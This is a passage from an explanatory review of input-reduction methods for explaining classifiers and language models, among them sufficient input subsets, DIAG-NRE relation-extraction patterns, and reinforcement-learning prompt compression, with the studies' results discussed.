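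The sufficiency scores changed much less on the other five datasets, by less than four points each. In four of these, the input includes a question or claim that Hase and colleagues never erased, so the classifier always had some intact text. The risk of accidental sufficiency seems to vary considerably between tasks, so the SNLI result may not apply to spam filters or hotel reviews.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests more cleanly whether a classifier can handle gaps. A text with every token masked contains no evidence, so the best strategy is to always predict the most common label. Models with ordinary training did worse than this. Models that had also trained on masked texts matched it and performed no worse on full texts, though they needed about twice as many passes through the data.

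Random gaps still differ somewhat from an agent's, because an agent chooses which words to erase. Hase and colleagues note that training the classifier on real explanations would match its final use exactly, but could require up to 1,000 times as many classifier runs. A trained agent would avoid most of these extra runs because it chooses which words to keep in one pass. However, the agent and the classifier could then learn a code for the label, as jointly trained networks can, a risk that random erasure avoids.

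Feng and colleagues tried a different repair. They trained their models further on a mixture of normal examples and reduced ones. For the normal examples the goal was the correct answer, and for the reduced ones it was as much uncertainty as possible. The training maximized

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where x is a normal input with correct label y, x̃ is a reduced input, and f gives the model's probabilities. H is entropy, which is highest when all the labels are equally likely, and λ sets the weight of the second goal.

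Average fragment length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, and by less on SNLI (1.50 to 2.20) and VQA (2.30 to 2.87). The SQuAD fragment "did" became "spend Astor money on ?", which most people would find a much better explanation. Human accuracy on the SQuAD fragments rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and the model's accuracy on full questions rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0.

Feng and colleagues trained for uncertainty on randomly shortened inputs, then measured how far they could shorten an input. The training didn't lengthen the remaining fragments. This need not conflict with the success of random erasure for Hase and colleagues, who trained for the correct label and measured accuracy on inputs with gaps.

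Feng and colleagues' repair can make a classifier unsure about short fragments that are good evidence. "Superb" alone is a sound reason to call a review positive, and a classifier trained to be unsure about it would need more words for no good reason. Longpre and colleagues tested a simplified version of the repair on six question-answering datasets. On average, performance fell by only 0.2 F1 points on the dataset used for training, but by 2.7 on other datasets. The losses on other datasets ranged from 0.6 points for a model trained on HotpotQA to 5.9 for one trained on SearchQA. These results fit their view that some of the fragments contain useful signals.

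Both repairs change the model, and as Hsia and colleagues point out about retraining in general, the new model is no longer the one we set out to explain. If a bank's classifier rejected a loan last week, a retrained version can't show why, even if it makes nearly all the same decisions. To avoid this, the bank would have to train the classifier to handle gaps before using it. That is often reasonable for a developer, but an outside auditor usually has to take the classifier as it is.

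### Do current language models still behave this way?

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2017 and 2019, but researchers still test explanations of newer models by removing words. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations of six language models partly by deleting tokens, and notes that deletion can make the input less like normal text.

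The closest recent experiment to input reduction shortens a prompt instead of the text to be classified. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with a prompt that used worked examples to teach language models to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They removed pieces of it as long as the models still gave the same output on two test requests. They could remove an average of 65.3% of the characters across six models, and a maximum of 87.3% with Llama-3.3-70B, one of the largest models tested.

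The text that remained made more sense than "did". The models mostly needed the labels and logical expressions, which show what the output should look like, and could do without the explanatory prose. But this was a small case study of one kind of prompt, and the requests stayed complete.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, removed the evidence instead of the question. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, SQuAD questions with progressively less of the paragraph and sampled ten answers each time. He measured confidence as the share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. In a group of 148 questions that the model needed the paragraph to answer, accuracy fell to 0.05 when the paragraph was gone, but confidence fell only to 0.52.

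The accuracy is low partly because van Buuren included only questions on which the model did much worse without the paragraph. He also required its answers to vary when the paragraph was missing, which excluded the most overconfident cases. In the full sample of 400, there were 41 questions on which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Without the paragraph, for example, it said that AFC stood for "Asian Football Confederation" instead of "American Football Conference". That is a sensible answer to the question on its own, so even a confident mistake on an incomplete input can be reasonable.

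Instructions can also greatly change how a model handles missing information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested what models do when reference material covers only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, but made none when one added sentence in the prompt told it to stay within the material. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%. A language model used as a classifier might also become more cautious if its prompt explained that some words had been erased. The kept set would then depend on the wording of that explanation as well as on the method of erasing.

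Stronger models may also succeed on fragments legitimately, by inferring what is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests when given only the answer options. Their written reasoning showed that they sometimes used shallow tricks, but sometimes worked out what the question must have been and then solved it.

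A model that can fill in missing words might reconstruct "Joachim_Fest was born in Berlin" from the name, "born" and "Berlin". Those three tokens would be enough for its prediction because it could guess the rest, even if it used the other words when reading the full sentence. Changing "was" to "wasn't" in the full sentence would show whether the model uses that word, since its answer should change if it does.

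None of these studies repeats Feng and colleagues' word-by-word reduction on one of the strongest current models, so it isn't known whether such a model would still answer the question about Tesla from "did" alone.

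## What the kept tokens have shown about models

A kept set from one text may be peculiar to that text. Words that recur in the kept sets of hundreds of texts are more likely to reflect something the classifier learned, so researchers collect kept sets from many texts, generalize them so that similar ones can be grouped, and count the groups.

A raw count of how often each word is kept can mislead because common words appear in many kept sets. Suppose an agent keeps a tenth of all the tokens in a collection of reviews, including 200 of the 5,000 occurrences of "the" and 40 of the 50 occurrences of "refund". "Refund" is the more interesting word despite its lower count, because the agent keeps it 80% of the time, compared with 4% for "the" and 10% for tokens overall.

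### From kept tokens to patterns

Zheng and colleagues studied 14 LSTM classifiers for relation extraction, the task of deciding whether a sentence states a particular relation between two named things. Ten worked on *New York Times* articles (NYT) and four on a second collection (UW).

The training labels came from distant supervision, in which a program labels sentences using a database of facts. If the database lists Milan as Letizia Moratti's birthplace, the program assigns the birthplace label to every sentence that mentions both. It therefore mislabels "Mayor Letizia_Moratti of Milan disdainfully dismissed it". It also misses "Marjorie_Kellogg was born in Santa_Barbara", because the database doesn't contain that fact.

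After training the agents, Zheng and colleagues turned each kept set into a pattern in three steps:

1. Replace the two names with their types, such as PERSON and CITY.
2. List the other kept words in their original order.
3. Record each gap between neighboring kept tokens as zero, short (1 to 3 tokens), medium (4 to 9) or long (10 or more).

For example, if the agent keeps "Bhutto", "rally" and "Rawalpindi" in "Bhutto vowed to hold a rally in Rawalpindi on Friday", the pattern is PERSON, a medium gap, "rally", a short gap, CITY.

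The agent found only that these three tokens preserve the prediction, but the pattern generalizes to any person, any city and any words in the gaps. The classifier might instead have memorized that Bhutto and Rawalpindi go together, in which case the pattern would misdescribe it. Running the classifier on the same sentence with other names would show which is the case.

Many patterns overlap. For example, the pattern "PERSON [short gap] born [short gap] CITY" matches every sentence that the more specific "born in" pattern matches, so people don't need to check both. Zheng and colleagues arranged the patterns in a hierarchy and dropped those whose matches a broader pattern covered. They ranked the rest by how many sentences had produced them and kept up to 20 per task.

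People then judged ten matches of each pattern, or about 200 sentences per task. A pattern counted as support for the relation if at least nine matches were correct, and counted against it if none were. Ten sentences is a small sample, so a pattern that is right 70% of the time would still pass as supporting about 15% of the time, and one that is right 20% of the time would count against the relation about 11% of the time. At least one bad pattern passed as supporting and lowered the results for places of death in the NYT collection until later patterns made up for it.

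### "Mayor" as evidence of a birthplace

The patterns that counted against a relation reveal the most about the classifier, because the agent kept their words to preserve a prediction even though those words don't state the relation. One such pattern for birthplaces was "mayor", PERSON, short gap, CITY. One for places of death was the "rally" pattern above.

Both patterns come from the copied labels. Some mayors were born in the city they govern, so the program labels sentences about their work as statements of birthplace. An assassin killed Benazir Bhutto in Rawalpindi in 2007 as she left a rally, so any sentence that mentions her and the city gets the place-of-death label. Of the 87 sentences that matched the "rally" pattern, 40 (46%) had this label, compared with 1.4% of the whole collection. A classifier that relied on "rally" had therefore learned its training data correctly, and the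 fault was in the labels.

Across the 14 tasks, people approved 176 patterns as supporting a relation and marked 49 as counting against one. Forty-one of the 49 concerned places of birth or death. For birthplaces in the UW collection, 15 of at most 20 patterns counted against the relation, so the classifier's most common evidence there was mostly wrong.

It is less clear how strongly the classifier relied on any one of these words. Zheng and colleagues don't report the classifier's confidence on the sentences that produced each pattern. For rare relations, such as birthplace in the NYT data, the agents probably trained on many sentences where that confidence was low. A direct test would be to replace "mayor" with "critic" in the full sentences and measure how far the confidence falls.

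### What the patterns added to training

Zheng and colleagues used the patterns to correct the copied labels. For each sentence, the copied label and every matching pattern each vote for or against the relation. Each of these sources has an accuracy α, measured on the sentences that people checked. The odds that the relation holds start even. A vote for the relation multiplies the odds by α/(1 − α), and a vote against it divides them by the same factor.

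Suppose the copied label indicates a birthplace with an accuracy of 0.60, and the "mayor" pattern indicates otherwise with an accuracy of 0.95. The odds of a birthplace are then 1.5 × 0.053 = 0.079, or a probability of about 7%. In the study, the corrected label was 0.0 for the Moratti sentence and 1.0 for the Kellogg sentence.

They then trained new classifiers on the corrected labels and tested them on human-labeled sentences. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. "Human labels added" means they mixed the same 200 human judgments directly into the training data. RLRE is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to select training sentences with correct labels.

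| Task | Copied labels | Human labels added | RLRE | DIAG-NRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT, mean of 10 tasks | 55.1 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| UW, mean of 4 tasks | 49.4 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 53.7 |
| NYT, administrative divisions | 16.4 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 60.7 |
| NYT, birthplaces | 39.8 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 65.5 |
| UW, birthplaces | 46.9 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 57.5 |
| NYT, capitals | 50.8 | 54.0 | 66.1 | 56.0 |
| NYT, one place contains another | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
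| UW, nationality | 48.7 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

One task, administrative divisions, accounts for about 42% of the total NYT gain. The copied labels for this relation were usually right when present but missed about two-thirds of the true cases that people checked. Patterns such as "in" followed by a CITY, a short gap and a COUNTRY restored many of the missing labels, and the classifier found 44.8% of the true cases in the test set, up from 9.1%. The other nine NYT tasks gained 6.7 points on average.

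The gain on NYT birthplaces is less certain because only 16 test sentences state a birthplace. The new classifier found about ten of them on average, up from about five. The UW test set has 458 such sentences, so its gain of 10.6 points is better evidence. Tasks whose copied labels were already accurate, such as deciding whether one place contains another, had little room to improve.

The "human labels added" column shows that the patterns helped more than the 200 human judgments alone. The patterns applied those judgments to every matching sentence in the training data.

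Zheng and colleagues never compared the agent with another way of extracting patterns. A much simpler program could count which words occur near the two names in positively labeled sentences, and the same people could check its 20 most common patterns. The program would surely find "born", and it might find "mayor" too, since the association is in the labels. They also didn't test patterns from a plain search such as SIS, or patterns written by experts. The study therefore supports having people check automatically generated patterns, but it doesn't show that an agent is needed to generate them.

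Better labels also don't prove that the kept sets were faithful, because a pattern containing "born" would improve the labels even if the original classifier had ignored the word.

### Comparing two networks by their kept sets

Carter and colleagues generalized from the sets that SIS found by using clusters instead of patterns. They measured the distance between two kept sets as one minus their Jaccard similarity, so {smell, amazing, wonderful} and {amazing, wonderful} are 1/3 apart. The DBSCAN algorithm then formed clusters where many sets were close together and left out isolated sets.

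They used the clusters to compare two networks that rated beer aroma, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN). The CNN applies 128 detectors to every run of three words and keeps each detector's strongest response. The two networks were about equally accurate on test reviews, where their ratings had correlations of 0.756 and 0.741 with the reviewers' own.

Carter and colleagues clustered the kept sets from both networks together and calculated what share of each cluster came from the LSTM. These are some of the clusters for positive ratings:

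| Typical kept sets in the cluster | Share from the LSTM |
|---|---|
| {complex, aroma} | 70% |
| {pineapple, mango}, {best, smelling} | 47% |
| {great}, {amazing}, {wonderful} | 21% |
| {excellent} | 5% |
| {delicious} | 0% |
| {very, nice} | 0% |

The CNN often needed only a short phrase of general praise, and "delicious" describes taste rather than aroma. The LSTM relied more on combinations of words related to aroma. Carter and colleagues conclude that the CNN is worse at telling praise of a beer's aroma from praise of its other qualities. The models differ only in degree, since a fifth of the cluster around "great" came from the LSTM. On the 994 reviews with human-marked passages, the CNN's predictions still correlated more closely with the ratings than the LSTM's did (0.662 against 0.598). The CNN's weakness would matter most for beers that taste good but smell bad.

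The clusters for negative ratings are more worrying because they suggest that the networks learned to rate a beer's smell partly by its type or brand. The word "adjunct" alone was sufficient in 42 kept sets, all from the CNN. Adjuncts are ingredients such as rice or corn that brewers use alongside malt, often in cheap lagers. The word "budweiser" was sufficient in 22 sets, in a cluster that came mostly from the CNN. A developer could test for this bias by changing only the brand name in a favorable review.

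Token sets that were sufficient for one network usually weren't sufficient for the other. This suggests that the two networks relied on different evidence, but they might also respond differently to removed tokens. Longpre and colleagues found that even copies of one model trained with different random seeds can produce partly different fragments. Comparing two LSTMs trained with different seeds would show how much disagreement to expect when the architecture is the same.

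Carter and colleagues also tested SIS on 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists have already identified short sequences that many of these proteins bind to, so the right answer is better known here. The kept sets matched these sequences more closely than the competing methods' explanations did. This is good evidence that kept sets can recover a real pattern that an accurate network has learned, although DNA has only four letters and is much simpler than English.

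### When people would have chosen other words

Carter and colleagues measured how well the human-marked sentences about aroma preserved the LSTM's rating. They subtracted its output on the full review from its output on those sentences alone, so a score near zero means the sentences are enough to preserve the rating. The score was 0.003 for one review and −0.304 for another, where the output fell from 0.928 to 0.624, far below the threshold of 0.85. They suggest that the network may have overfitted in the second case, learning quirks of its training data.

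Namazov and colleagues report that legal experts disagreed with the passages that two methods selected to explain predictions about human-rights cases. Either the extraction method or the classifier could be at fault, and running the classifier on the experts' own passages helps to tell which. If an expert's passage preserves the prediction, the text probably contains more than one set of tokens sufficient for it, and the method returned a different one. If it doesn't, the prediction depended on something that the expert left out.

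### Code models and reduced inputs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied SIS to models that search for code, summarize it and detect duplicate bug reports. SIS reduced one search query, "Read a text file line by line", to "red" and "lin". They consider such fragments meaningless and conclude that the models don't understand their tasks. But "red" and "lin" look like "read" and "line" with one letter missing from each, and they name "read" and "line" as the query's most important words, so in this case the model may have relied on the same words a person would.

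The main experiments compared models trained on reduced inputs with models trained on fuller inputs. DeepCS, a code-search tool, had a success rate of 0.51 for its top result after ordinary training and 0.42 after training with 80% of the input masked. XLNet scored 0.94 on movie-review sentiment when trained on SIS sets and 0.97 when trained with 15% of the input masked.

These results show that a model can learn the task from the reduced inputs, but not that a model trained on full inputs ignores the rest. The SIS results are especially hard to interpret because the sets were chosen to preserve an earlier model's predictions, so the choice of tokens could itself reveal the label.

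A more direct approach is to leave the model unchanged and reduce its inputs. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) and *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) do this for code models with delta debugging. Here, the technique repeatedly removes parts of the input and keeps the removals that preserve the model's prediction, until dropping any single remaining element would change it.

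Code suits this kind of test because people can often check what the reduced program does. If a classifier still reports a security flaw after the reduction has removed the flawed lines, it must be responding to something else in the program.

### Agents that shorten prompts

Much recent work on token-keeping agents aims to shorten the prompts of large language models, because longer prompts take more time and money to process. These agents resemble DIAG-NRE, but whether the tokens they keep explain anything depends on what the reward trains them to preserve.

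In an early example close to the original idea, Jung and Kim (2023), in *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to delete prompt tokens while keeping a language model's output nearly the same. The reward is the share of tokens deleted if the new output has a ROUGE-L overlap score of at least 0.9 with the original, and −0.01 otherwise. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both outputs.

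The agent deleted about a quarter of the tokens on average. Jung and Kim counted its choices over 4.47 million tokens and found that it deleted "a" 97.9% of the time and "the" 83.9% of the time. It also nearly always deleted some word endings, such as the "ribe" in "Describe". These counts show which tokens the model doesn't need, but little about why it gave a particular answer.

The agent trained with GPT2-XL, but its deletions also worked for other models, including the much stronger GPT-3.5. When ChatGPT compared GPT-3.5's answers with and without the deletions, it preferred the answers to the shortened prompts 49.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The agent had apparently learned which tokens are redundant in general. This is useful for saving money, but an explanation should identify what one particular model relied on.

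Later agents are further from explaining a model. *Dynamic Compressing Prompts for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts for GPT-4o mini, but its reward measures changes in the output of a smaller stand-in model. The reward also increases with similarity between the shortened prompt and the original, so the agent may keep words that neither model uses. *PIS* (2025) similarly combines a reward for brevity with one for word overlap.

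On school math problems, Hu and colleagues' agent reached 77.0% accuracy with prompts of 343 tokens, and a version that chose at random reached 76.0% with 428. Because random choices did nearly as well, the tokens the agent kept reveal very little about how the model solved the problems.

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EffComp*, reward correct answers instead of preserved ones. Their agent selects sentences from retrieved documents, and its reward is

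r = α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) if the answer is correct, and −(1 − α)(1 − τ) if it is wrong

where τ is the share of the text kept and α sets the importance of accuracy. A correct answer earns more when the text is shorter, and a wrong one loses less when the text is longer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on 500 questions rose from 28.0% to 45.0% when it read only the kept sentences, which made the documents about 44 times shorter. So its answers must have changed on at least 17% of the questions, and for those questions the kept sentences can't explain the answer it gave with the full documents.

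The agent's choices agreed well with people's. It kept 91.1% of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering. Part of this agreement came from a first training phase that taught it to keep sentences containing the correct answer, but without that phase it still kept 84.1%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore lead an agent to keep the sentences a question requires, whether or not a given model would have used them.

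Some recent work does use deletion to learn what a language model needs. *AGORA* (2026) shortens a language model's history during a multi-step task. It removes whole steps and is trained on whether removing them would change the model's next action. The paper argues that deleting predictable tokens fails here because those tokens often carry the meaning of an action.

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) uses a greedy search, instead of an agent, to remove tokens from the reasoning that models write before they answer. It groups the tokens by function and compares how many in each group remain with how many would remain after uniform deletion. Most of the deleted text was narrative filler, while key quantities and calculation steps usually remained. Uniform deletion is a suitable comparison, so the counts support a claim about what the reasoning needs.

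*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) makes the search much easier by considering only unbroken stretches of text that end at the most recent token. It looks for the shortest stretch from which a language model confidently predicts the correct next token. A text of 1,000 tokens has only 1,000 such stretches, so the measurement is practical on large collections of text. But it covers only correct predictions, so it can't help explain a model's mistakes.

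### How the tokens combine, and what they hide

A kept set shows which tokens are enough for a prediction but not how the classifier combines them. Suppose two hotel-review classifiers both have the kept set {good, value} at a threshold of 0.80. The first treats the words as separate pieces of evidence, while the second responds only when both are present.

| Words left | Separate evidence | Both words needed |
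|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "good" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "value" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first classifier, each word multiplies the odds of "positive" by nine, whether or not the other is present. In the second, neither word has any effect alone. Four runs are enough to tell the classifiers apart, but the agent keeps the same tokens for both.

Word order needs a separate test. The second classifier might depend on the phrase "good value", or on the two words appearing anywhere in the review. DIAG-NRE's patterns include word order and distance, but its agent never moved a word, so the order and distance describe the sentences and may not affect the classifier's prediction.

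Researchers can also look for sufficient sets among the components inside a model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found sets of two to 21 components, out of tens of thousands, that were enough to reproduce a prediction. Random sets of the same size never reproduced it. These results exclude predictions for which the search found no sufficient set. Such sets help researchers locate where a model combines its evidence, but they don't describe the calculation the components perform.

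Redundant evidence also distorts both the individual explanations and the counts. Suppose 100 sentences contain "mayor", 60 of them also contain "born", and either word is enough for the birthplace classifier. If the agent keeps only "born" when both words appear, it will keep "mayor" in just 40 sentences, even though "mayor" was enough in all 100. If all 100 contained "born", the count for "mayor" would be zero, and the developer would learn of the fault only when the classifier received a sentence about a mayor that didn't mention a birth.
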